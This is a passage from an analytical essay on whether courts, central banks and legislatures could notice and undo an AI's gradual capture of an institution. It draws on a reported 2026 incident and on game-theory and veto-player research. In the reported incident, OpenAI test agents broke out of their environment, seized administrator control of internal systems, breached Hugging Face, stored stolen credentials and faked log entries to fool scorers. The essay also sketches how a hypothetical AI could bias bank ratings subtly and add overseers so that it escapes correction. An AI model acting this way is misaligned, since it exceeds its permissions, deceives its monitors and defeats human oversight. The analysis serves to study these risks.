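| 26 June–4 July | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test. |
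| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the takeover on 5 July, shut the system down and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. |
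| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and made this public the next day. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly, but not in time to stop the agents from taking credentials and private code. The agents first ran their own commands on its servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July and had lost their access by the end of Monday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company's logs show 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including earlier activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that sorts security signals and that connected several of them. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

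But Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. In its notice of 16 July, the company said it could not tell which AI model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The attack in fact came from a leading AI company's own test, which nobody had meant to aim at Hugging Face.

The two companies needed each other's information to work this out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory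 during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the case. The exchange is good evidence for pluralism, because two organisations with separate records found together what neither had found alone. But it depended on both being willing to share what they knew, and a captured regulator might not do so, because an AI would be drafting its replies.

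### Why OpenAI was slower

OpenAI had a sign of trouble by 26 May but did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, eight weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff saw a good deal at the time, and the reasons they did not respond fully would probably apply to a regulator too.

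People can dismiss a warning sign when it has an innocent explanation. On 27 June, a security tool reported that something inside OpenAI's research systems was scanning for open ports, a common early step in an attack. Staff traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability, where some hacking is normal, and let the test continue. A captured regulator would have plenty of innocent explanations too. If someone asks why a bank received a lenient rating, the AI system can point to the bank's good record on some other measure, and that explanation may well be true.

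Another reason is that none of the people who saw part of the problem could have acted on all of it. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board when they dealt with the Artifactory failure in early July. They closed the holes they had found, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt system came online. OpenAI now plans to set rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards and who may stop a test.

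The response was much firmer when the agents damaged something that the noticing party needed. Hugging Face found intruders in its own systems. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of Artifactory because the system had stopped working, and the alert that finally led them to stop the tests came from an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI therefore learned that its agents had attacked another company only after they had also attacked OpenAI. These detections worked like fire alarms, which respond to damage already under way, and they came at roughly the speed one would expect of such alarms.

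Where the agents did little harm, nobody seems to have stopped them for some time. On 26 May they used six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had carelessly left in public, and set up a small program on Hugging Face's site that relayed their requests to the rest of the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. From 9 to 13 July the agents also used somebody's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI's staff traced that account on 19–20 July. The owners of the tokens and the account had lost almost nothing, so they had little reason to look for misuse.

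### Outside inspectors

After the attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records, the closest this case came to a police patrol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasons comes from their review.

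OpenAI set the terms of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the early signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI itself. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, and allowed it to remove non-public information from the text. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, has, and thought the law should perhaps require it after serious incidents. An AI that had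 captured an institution would have at least as much interest as OpenAI in choosing the dates an investigation covered.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and expect there are others. They saw no sign that it had lied, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

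At least 96 of the transcripts also contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says in its own report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI was describing only other runs, such as those from training. If the AI in the hypothetical case also kept the regulator's files, a central bank inspector would be relying on records the AI could have altered.

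### What gradual influence leaves behind

The agents broke into systems, and break-ins leave evidence that is easy to recognise once somebody looks. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 areas of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages. Nobody needed to debate whether an AI should have created those accounts, so the Hugging Face case is an easy test of whether institutions notice what an AI is doing. It is also only one case, although Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

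OpenAI's report does include an example of gradual change, which the company took much longer to see. After the attack, OpenAI went back through the written reasoning its models had produced during training. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had probed parts of their environment that were off limits, and they did so more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, became much more common. OpenAI had the records and some of the best tools in the world for reading them, but it measured these trends only after the attack had given it a reason to look and examples of what to look for.

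A regulator whose ratings slowly change might never have a break-in of this sort. Each lenient rating is one that an honest examiner might give, so only the pattern of ratings is evidence. Suppose an honest regulator would give half of the favoured banks its best rating, and the AI gives it to 60 percent of them. A statistician comparing the favoured banks with similar ones would need about 390 ratings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If there are 20 favoured banks and each is rated once a year, collecting that many ratings would take more than 19 years. If the AI gave the best rating to 90 percent of the favoured banks, 20 ratings from each group would be enough, and the statistician could collect them in a year.

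An AI that took only small favours could therefore escape this kind of check for a long time. The statistician would also have to guess which banks to compare, and nobody would think to sort them by their loans to companies that run copies of the AI unless they already suspected the AI.

As a more direct check, the central bank could have its own examiners rate a random sample of banks from scratch each year, without seeing the ratings from the regulator's system. Where the two ratings differed, the examiners could look into why without needing a theory about who was benefiting. They would need the right to see the banks' original documents, because summaries written by the regulator's system would carry the same bias, and they would need to know how to rate a bank without the system's help.

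## Would the institutions that noticed act together?

Suppose the central bank's examiners have rated their own sample of banks and found that the regulator's AI system favours banks that lend to companies running copies of it. The central bank can't switch the system off. It needs a court to annul the ratings, parliament to change the regulator's powers or the finance ministry to cut its budget, and some of those bodies may be benefiting from the AI. Political scientists have studied a problem with the same structure, in which a ruler abuses some of his subjects and the rest must decide whether to help them.

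### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. He argued that a democracy is stable only if it is in officials' own interest to respect its limits. In his game, a ruler faces two groups. The ruler can leave both alone, wrong one of them or wrong both. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the ruler, and a challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

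The numbers here come from a version that the economists Cason and Mui (2012) built for laboratory experiments in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. If the ruler leaves everyone alone, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. A group he wrongs loses 6, of which he takes 3 and the rest is wasted. When he wrongs A alone, he passes 1 of his 3 to B to keep B on his side. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not it succeeds. If both groups challenge, he gets nothing and each group gets 7.

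Once the ruler has wronged A, these are the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order:

| | B goes along | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes along** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **A challenges** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

B gets 9 by going along, whatever A does, but would get only 8 by challenging without A and 7 by challenging with A, so B goes along. A can work this out, and a lone challenge would leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A goes along too. The ruler gets 8 instead of the 6 he would have had by leaving everyone alone. The abuse is stable because none of the three can do better by changing only their own choice. Economists call such an outcome an equilibrium.

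Neither group in this game is captured, and both know exactly what the ruler has done. The first two conditions of the protective argument therefore hold, but the abuse continues.

A ruler who wrongs both groups would run a greater risk. If they go along, he gets 12 and each of them gets 2. But each would get 7 if both resisted, so each would want to resist if it expected the other to. Paying B removes that danger and lowers his payoff by 1.

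A and B would both gain from resisting if they could share the proceeds. Resisting together gives them 14 in total, against 11 if they go along. If A paid B 3 for its help, A would end up with 4 instead of 2, and B with 10 instead of 9. But the game doesn't allow such payments, and even if it did, A would be tempted to keep the money once the ruler had fallen. Real institutions can sometimes make this kind of bargain in public, for example when a finance ministry backs a central bank in return for a share of the regulator's powers.

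The groups may also do better if they expect to face the ruler repeatedly. Weingast showed that they can then protect each other if each resists every abuse, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group fails to resist, both give up resisting and the ruler wrongs them both in every later round. Under this rule, B gains 2 in the current round by going along (9 instead of 7) but loses 6 in each later round (2 instead of 8). If a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times the same payoff now, B does better by resisting when 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is more than 2. This is true whenever *d* is above one quarter, so even rather impatient groups could protect each other in this way.

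The repeated game has other equilibria, including one in which the ruler wrongs A in every round and nobody ever resists him. Each group's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the payoffs alone don't determine those expectations.

A constitution might help them act together. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution creates focal points, publicly known lines that help citizens coordinate when an official crosses one. They also think it must lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and elites. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, adds that constitutions often come out of crises, citing England's Glorious Revolution as a main example.

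A law that forbids agencies to let an AI system decide which banks to inspect could serve as a focal point for AI. The court, the central bank and the finance ministry would only have to agree on whether the system had made that decision, not on whether the regulator had been captured. However, a careful AI could avoid triggering such a law. In the hypothetical case, the system only recommends which banks to inspect, and the staff sign the decisions.

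### The game in the laboratory

If players care only about money and meet once, letting A and B talk should change nothing, because B earns more by going along and so has no reason to keep a promise to resist. Cason and Mui tested this prediction, along with the effect of repeated play, on 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia.

Participants played in groups of three, with one leader and two responders, and kept the same role throughout. The instructions did not mention abuse or resistance. The leader picked one of four "earnings squares", and then each responder picked X or Y. Afterwards everyone saw what the others in their group had chosen and earned. Most sessions lasted about 50 rounds, and participants typically earned US$25 to US$40 at Purdue and A$30 to A$60 at Monash.

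The sessions differed in how long a group stayed together. In some, the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, which comes close to playing the game once. In others, the groups lasted eight rounds, and in others still, the whole session. In a fourth arrangement, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and reshuffled the groups whenever it showed an eight.

In about half of the sessions, the two responders could also send each other a message in each round, after seeing what the leader did and before choosing themselves. The message could only be X or Y, and it was not binding. The leader knew that the responders were exchanging messages but could not read them.

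| How long a group lasted | Rounds with abuse, no messages | Rounds with abuse, messages | Abuses both resisted, no messages | Abuses both resisted, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random, eight rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning, and its last two columns count only cases where the leader wronged one responder and rewarded the other. Messages reduced abuse in all four arrangements, although the evidence is weaker for the eight-round groups. Keeping groups together also helped, but by itself it did no better than messages between strangers. Even in the best arrangement, leaders abused someone in 44 percent of rounds.

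The leaders quickly learned to divide the responders. Nearly half of all attempts to abuse both responders came in the first ten rounds, and the responders defeated 69 percent of those early attempts. After round ten, about 95 percent of the abuses targeted only one responder.

### The beneficiary's choice

When the leader wronged only one responder, resistance could succeed only if the other responder, who was making money from the abuse, helped. Cason and Mui explain this help by supposing that some people dislike the leader's behaviour enough to give up money to stop it. Such a person still runs a risk, because she doesn't know whether the other responder is like her. Suppose the leader wrongs A, and B resists. In the next round the leader can wrong B instead and reward A. If A cares only about money, A will go along, and B will be the victim for the rest of the game.

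The leaders did use this strategy. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games that settled into regular abuse. In nine of these games, only the favoured responder had resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on that responder in eight of the nine. In another 13, both responders had resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on the previously favoured one in ten of the 13.

To check whether fear of this punishment was holding people back, Cason and Mui ran more sessions in which they randomly swapped the two responders' labels every round. The groups stayed together, but a leader could no longer tell who had resisted before. Favoured responders resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. That was a bigger increase than messages produced in groups that lasted equally long.

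The content of the messages mattered a great deal when the favoured responder was the one offering to resist. These are the combined counts from all the sessions with messages:

| Who announced that they would resist | Cases | Both then resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 25 (2%) |
| Only the favoured responder | 173 | 33 (19%) |
| Both | 571 | 337 (59%) |

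A victim who promises to fight tells the other side little, since victims are expected to want help anyway. In the regulator case, complaints from the banks that get extra inspections would do little to persuade the finance ministry. An admission from a favoured bank that its ratings were too generous would be much better evidence that resistance could succeed. Even so, in about two fifths of the cases where both responders promised to resist, at least one did not.

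In a later experiment, reported in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui found that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when responders could write to each other freely instead of choosing from restricted messages. Officials from different institutions can usually talk at length, so the 58 percent figure may be the better guide to how they would behave.

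Cason and Mui point out that messages between subordinates are safer than open resistance only while the leader can't see them, so leaders have a reason to make those messages observable. Their example is a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names. Officials who suspected an AI would need a way to talk to each other that did not pass through it.

Resistance also worked better early. In the randomly ending groups with messages, responders jointly resisted 33 percent of abuses in the first three rounds and 16 percent later on. Part of this drop arose because the leader often stopped where early resistance succeeded, so the remaining abuses were mostly in groups that had already failed to resist jointly. Lasting success usually involved resistance by the favoured responder. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried at some point to divide the responders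 but ended by leaving both alone, and the favoured responder had resisted in 26 of them.

### From students to institutions

The decision-makers in these experiments were individual students, whereas a court or a central bank decides as a body. That difference may not matter much. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced every decision-maker with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance, and communication still helped.

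Other features of the laboratory make resistance look easier than it would be against an AI. The leader could not raise his offer to a responder who hesitated. Both responders saw the abuse immediately and knew how much it had cost and how much they would lose by resisting. A finance ministry deciding whether to help the central bank would have to estimate all of this, and the estimates might come from staff who would rather keep the AI.

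But the game also makes resistance harder than it often is, because it requires everyone to take part. With only two responders, the leader needs to win over just one. In a country with many institutions, resistance may succeed without all of them. Suppose each institution has a 60 percent chance of joining the resistance, independently of the others. If the central bank needs two particular allies, it gets both 36 percent of the time. If any three out of five would do, it gets enough 68 percent of the time. If it needs all five, it gets them only 8 percent of the time. Pluralism helps with the third condition when the institutions can substitute for one another, and hurts when each of them can block the response.

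The rates also varied widely between sessions with identical instructions and payoffs. In the fifty-round sessions with messages, responders jointly resisted 89 percent of abuses in one session and none in another. Some groups evidently learned to trust each other and others never did, so the average rates don't give the odds for any particular country. A country's record of courts, ministries and central banks backing each other against earlier abuses would probably be a better guide.

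### Is a united response always better?

In Weingast's game, two groups choose whether to unite, and they succeed if they do. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built a model in which unity changes the odds of winning and is sometimes a disadvantage. They apply the model to a conflict between two human movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work. The other, which includes AI companies and their backers, wants to let AI replace workers.

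In the model, each side is made up of equal parts, which one can picture as territories in a line, with a border where the two sides meet. They fight one battle at a time, between the two territories at the border. The winner takes the loser's territory, the border moves, and the next battle begins. The conflict ends when one side has lost all its territories.

Let *m* be the number of parts in the defending movement and *n* the number of parts in its opponent. Let *s* be the opponent's total strength divided by the defenders' total strength, where strength includes money, people, public support and morale. A part's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its share of its own side's strength, so the defenders win each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). Their chance of winning the whole conflict, *q*, is

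q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

When *sm* equals *n*, both the top and the bottom of this fraction are zero, and the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*) instead.

Against an opponent that is fully united (*n* = 1), the defenders' chances of winning are:

| Opponent's relative strength, *s* | One united body | Two parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
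| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The defenders do best as one body against an equal or stronger opponent, but they do slightly better in two parts against an opponent a quarter as strong. Division makes each part weaker but lets the defenders survive a defeat. A single body facing a united opponent gets only one battle, which it wins 80 percent of the time at *s* = 0.25. Each of two parts wins a battle only two thirds of the time, but if one loses, the other can win back the lost ground and return the conflict to where it began. Their overall chance of winning therefore satisfies *q* = 2/3 + (1/3)(2/3)*q*, which gives 6/7, or 0.86. With five parts, each is so weak that the extra chances no longer make up for it.

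Park and Tegmark prove that when *s* is large enough, complete unity always gives the best chance of winning, and that the chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. They believe that *s* is this large in the real conflict because of AI companies' resources and the steady growth of AI capabilities.

The result implies that the independence required by the first condition is useful against a weak AI, because a few separate institutions can survive the defeat of one, but dangerous against a strong AI, which can easily beat a separate institution. But a court and a central bank can stay independent in their ordinary work and still act together against a captured regulator. The model doesn't include this possibility. The parts of a movement never help each other in battle, so "five parts" describes five institutions that answer to nobody else and also fight alone.

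The model leaves out much of what makes takeover without force hard to resist. Both sides know they are at war, so noticing the opponent is not a problem. A defeated part loses, whereas a captured institution might be used against its former allies. The opponent doesn't choose which part to approach or offer any part a deal, and its strength doesn't grow with its victories. Above all, Park and Tegmark's opponent is a human industry. It has customers, shareholders and employees who can change their minds, it lobbies largely in the open, and its own parts compete with one another. The model would be harder to apply to an AI that concealed its goals.

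Park and Tegmark extend the formula to let chance matter more or less in each battle and to allow an advantage for whichever side is fighting on its own territory. Home advantage seems plausible for institutions, because a court knows its own procedures better than any outsider does. It would be less plausible if the court had already handed those procedures over to an AI.

### Why members refuse to unite

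Even where unity improves the odds, a member may not want to pay for it. Park and Tegmark suppose that uniting costs each member *c* now and that victory brings a benefit *b* in every later period. If the movement reduces the number of its parts from *m*₀ to *m*₁, a member gains by agreeing when

(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (e^r − 1) > 1

where *r* is the rate at which the member discounts the future. The model requires unanimity, so any one member can block the union.

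Suppose a movement faces an opponent of equal strength and is deciding whether to merge its five parts into one, which would raise its chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.50. Each year after a victory is worth a fifth of the cost of uniting. If members discount the future at 5 percent a year, the expected gain from uniting is about 1.17 times its cost, so they agree. If they discount it at 20 percent, the gain falls to 0.27 times the cost and they refuse. An elected minister who expects to leave office in three years is in much the same position as a member who discounts at 20 percent.

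Members can also refuse because they misjudge the opponent. If they believed it to be ten times as strong as they are, they would expect unity to raise their chances only from 2 to 9 percent, and even the patient members would refuse. If they believed it to be very weak, they would expect to win anyway. Park and Tegmark call the first mistake defeatism and the second complacency. During a gradual AI takeover, institutions could quickly go from being sure they can handle the AI to being sure that nothing can be done.

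Some members would be worse off if the coalition won. For them *b* is negative, and they would refuse to unite even if it cost nothing. Park and Tegmark call them collaborationists, and the banks with lenient ratings are a clear example. The unanimity rule lets any one of them block the coalition. Letting willing institutions go ahead without the others avoids this problem, but the coalition then loses the resources of those who stay out.

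Park and Tegmark cite the Writers Guild of America as an example of people acting without waiting. Its members went on strike for 146 days in 2023 and won significant limits on the use of AI in their work. During the strike, Justine Bateman, an actor, writer and AI consultant, warned that the unions would no longer have this leverage in three years. But the writers were already organised, bargained together with the same employers and could withdraw their own labour. Institutions facing a captured regulator have no existing union, and they may need what they would have to withdraw, such as their use of the same AI system.

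### Lessons from the balance of power

Park and Tegmark also cite military history. In 1796 and 1797 Napoleon's 38,000 troops separated and defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian soldiers. In the North African campaign of 1940–41, a British force of 36,000 routed 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support each other. Park and Tegmark regard such cases as preliminary support for their model, but they chose cases in which a divided side lost, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often divided sides lose.

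The study of international relations offers a more systematic test. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they arm themselves or form alliances to stop it, and so no state comes to rule the rest. Modern European history has many examples, including the coalitions that finally defeated Napoleon. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues (2007) looked at eight other international systems covering more than two thousand years, and counted balancing as a failure when one state came to dominate the system. Some systems stayed balanced while others ended under a single dominant power, which contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

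The states of ancient China are the best-known example of rivals failing to unite against a common threat. For centuries several large states fought and allied with one another, and by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its remaining rivals. Those rivals had armies, experienced diplomats and good reason to fear conquest, but they could not keep a coalition together against an enemy they could see. It would be rash to assume that ministries and courts will do so against an AI that has never openly threatened them.

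The comparison with ancient states understates the danger in one way and overstates it in another. A conqueror must use some of its strength to garrison and govern the land it takes, while an AI that has captured one ministry can serve the next with little extra effort. But institutions within one country, unlike ancient states, have courts, a parliament and police above them that can enforce an alliance. A central bank that wins its case doesn't have to persuade every other agency to obey the judgment, because most of them already have a legal duty to, and officials who ignore it risk their jobs. This advantage depends on the courts and the people who enforce their rulings remaining free of the AI's control.

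### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and governments faced a version of this problem. Many people in both had noticed a danger that they described as common to everyone, and the question was who would act on it. They were mostly discussing the speed of AI development, not the capture of any institution. But the incentives are similar, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals.

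Late in the year, the news site Common Dreams reported on an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote, adding that avoiding this would probably require the whole industry to change course. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with the essay but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

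Wang's post committed Meta to nothing. It was like a message in the laboratory game that says only that both players ought to resist. The responders' messages in that game were not binding either, but they helped because each announced a particular choice, and the other responder could soon see whether the sender had kept to it. Rivals cannot check whether a company has followed an industry-wide appeal that names no action.

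A law could bind all the companies in a country at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than the best human minds. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. If the bill passed, a company that stopped would know that its American competitors had to stop too, which would remove the main reason for refusing to stop first. It would not bind developers abroad.

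The people calling for restraint also disagreed about what they were resisting. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, said that superintelligence was not coming and that the danger lay in the people who controlled the technology. Park and Tegmark had described a similar division in 2023, between people most worried about present harms and people most worried about future ones. People divided in this way can sometimes still form a coalition if they want the same measure for different reasons. Sanders appealed to both camps when he called for both a ban on superintelligence and a halt to the greed of technology "oligarchs".

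No legislature can bind two rival countries. In the United States, opponents of slowing AI development often argue that China would then develop superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the result as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten the other into doing the same. They argue that in a race, each country would risk being overtaken by the other, and both would risk war and losing control of AI altogether. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.

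Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on such a race. If they are right, the United States could move first on safety and give up less than its leaders fear. They recommend that it act on safety both alone and in cooperation with China. Their case depends on this judgement of Chinese intentions, which American officials may not share and which could become false if the United States speeds up.

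An agreement would also be difficult to check. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In Weingast's argument about repeated play, each side keeps resisting only because it can see that the other has done so. The students in the laboratory saw each other's choices after every round, but two governments that promised to limit AI training could not be so sure of each other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might eventually help monitor an agreement, but both governments would then have to trust the monitoring system.

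## Could the others undo the capture of one institution?

Even if the central bank, the finance ministry and most members of parliament agree that an AI has captured the regulator and are willing to act, they still need the legal power to change what the regulator does. In most democracies no single body has that power, because the system's designers wanted to stop one faction from seizing every agency. These limits can also protect a regulator that an AI has already captured.

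### Agencies with several superiors

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Britain usually has one, the governing party. A coalition government has one for each party whose votes it needs. In his book *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

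Tsebelis doesn't regard policy stability as good or bad in itself, since that depends on whether one likes the existing policy. An AI that needs a new law to gain power has to win the agreement of every veto player, but the same requirement protects an AI that already controls an agency, because its opponents now need the new law.

*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) models an agency that answers to several superiors at once, such as a president, a legislature and the courts. The agency sets a policy, and its superiors can replace it only with an alternative preferred by everyone whose consent they need. If the superiors disagree about which way to move the policy, it stays where the agency put it.

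Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how leniently the regulator treats banks, with 0 the strictest. Overruling the regulator takes a law approved by the lower house, the upper house and the president. The lower house wants the regulator at 2, the upper house at 5 and the president at 9.

Suppose the AI moves the regulator to 8. Both houses want it stricter, but the president prefers 8 to anything lower and blocks their law. A law making it more lenient would fail in both houses. At every position from 2 to 9, at least one of the three would block any change. Outside that range they agree on a change, so all three would bring a regulator at 10 down to 9. An AI that wants leniency can therefore move the regulator to 9, and it will stay there.

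If any two of the three could overrule the regulator, the two houses could act without the president. They might replace 9 with 2 at first, because the upper house is 3 away from 2 but 4 away from 9. The upper house and the president would then prefer to move from 2 to 5. Only 5 is stable, because any move away from it makes things worse for two of the three.

| What the overseers prefer | How many must agree | Positions the regulator can hold |
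|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | All three | 2 to 9 |
| 2, 9 | Both | 2 to 9 |
| 2, 5, 9 | Any two | Only 5 |
| 2, 5, 9, 10 | All four | 2 to 10 |
| 2, 5, 9, 10 | Any three | 5 to 9 |

The second row shows that the upper house adds nothing when everyone must agree, because its preference lies between those of the lower house and the president. Any change they both want would also suit the upper house. Tsebelis calls such a veto player absorbed. Adding a fourth overseer at 10 gives the AI more room, because that overseer will defend a regulator that the other three would all have corrected.

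Having more institutions involved makes it harder for an AI to keep a secret but easier for it to block a law, because it needs to capture only one of the bodies that must approve the law. If the AI had an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each of these veto players, it would have a 27 percent chance of winning over at least one of three and a 61 percent chance of winning over at least one of nine. It may not need to win over anyone, since the president in the example already likes lenient regulation.

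### How far the model can be trusted

The example assumes that the dispute is about a single issue, that each overseer prefers whatever is closest to its own position, that everyone knows where the regulator stands, and that nobody's preferences change. With other issues to bargain over, the houses might win the president's consent to stricter inspections by offering him something he wanted more. Tsebelis adds that a large chamber sometimes accepts small changes that one person with the chamber's average preferences would refuse, because different majorities can form inside it.

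Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2009), in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, object that most such models let overseers only accept or veto. Real overseers can also delay, amend and punish. A hostile committee can summon the head of the regulator every week until she gives way. But agencies can influence their overseers too, and historical research shows that some American agencies have changed what politicians and voters wanted. In the hypothetical case, a persuasive annual report from the regulator could move the upper house from 5 to 7 without anyone breaking a rule.

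They also point out that an agency whose overseers never reverse it may be fully obedient or completely out of control, because the record would look the same either way. The fact that Parliament has never had to overrule the regulator is therefore poor evidence that it could.

The European Community provides some support for the model's main prediction. Until the mid-1980s, every member government in practice had to agree to its laws, and the European Court of Justice advanced integration through rulings that the governments could not unite to reverse. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, let a qualified majority of governments decide many matters. Tsebelis reports that the Court's role then declined, as his theory predicts.

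Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, studied how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforced American workplace rules. The agency's freedom to make its own choices depended on how much the political institutions disagreed, but its general level of enforcement still followed the direction they moved. This suggests that overseers can steer an agency when they broadly agree, and that their disagreements leave it some freedom to act on its own.

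In a survey of American federal executives by Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), agencies that answered to several congressional committees reported less influence from Congress, according to Napolio's *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* (2025).

Napolio argues that agencies sometimes bring in extra overseers on purpose. If Congress wants to overturn a rule by the Department of Homeland Security, the bill goes to one committee in each chamber. If the department issued the rule jointly with the Department of Energy, the bill probably goes to four committees, and any of them can block it. Napolio examined 32 agencies over 24 years and found that they formed partnerships when the extra committees made it harder for Congress to act.

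Agencies also work together because their duties overlap, so a joint rule doesn't prove bad faith. The AI in the hypothetical case could take advantage of this by recommending that the regulator write its inspection rules jointly with the housing agency, whose overseers like easy mortgages. Officials would see ordinary cooperation, and parliament would have to persuade one more committee to overturn the rules.

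### Ways around the deadlock

A court can annul an unlawful decision without the other institutions' consent. If the law says that a human examiner must rate each bank, a judge could strike down ratings that staff signed without reading. The ruling would then stand, because the houses and the president couldn't agree on a law to reverse it. Tsebelis explains the American Supreme Court's power to order school desegregation this way. But a court has to wait for somebody to sue, and a lenient rating that falls within an examiner's discretion is legal. The same deadlock would also protect the rulings of a captured court.

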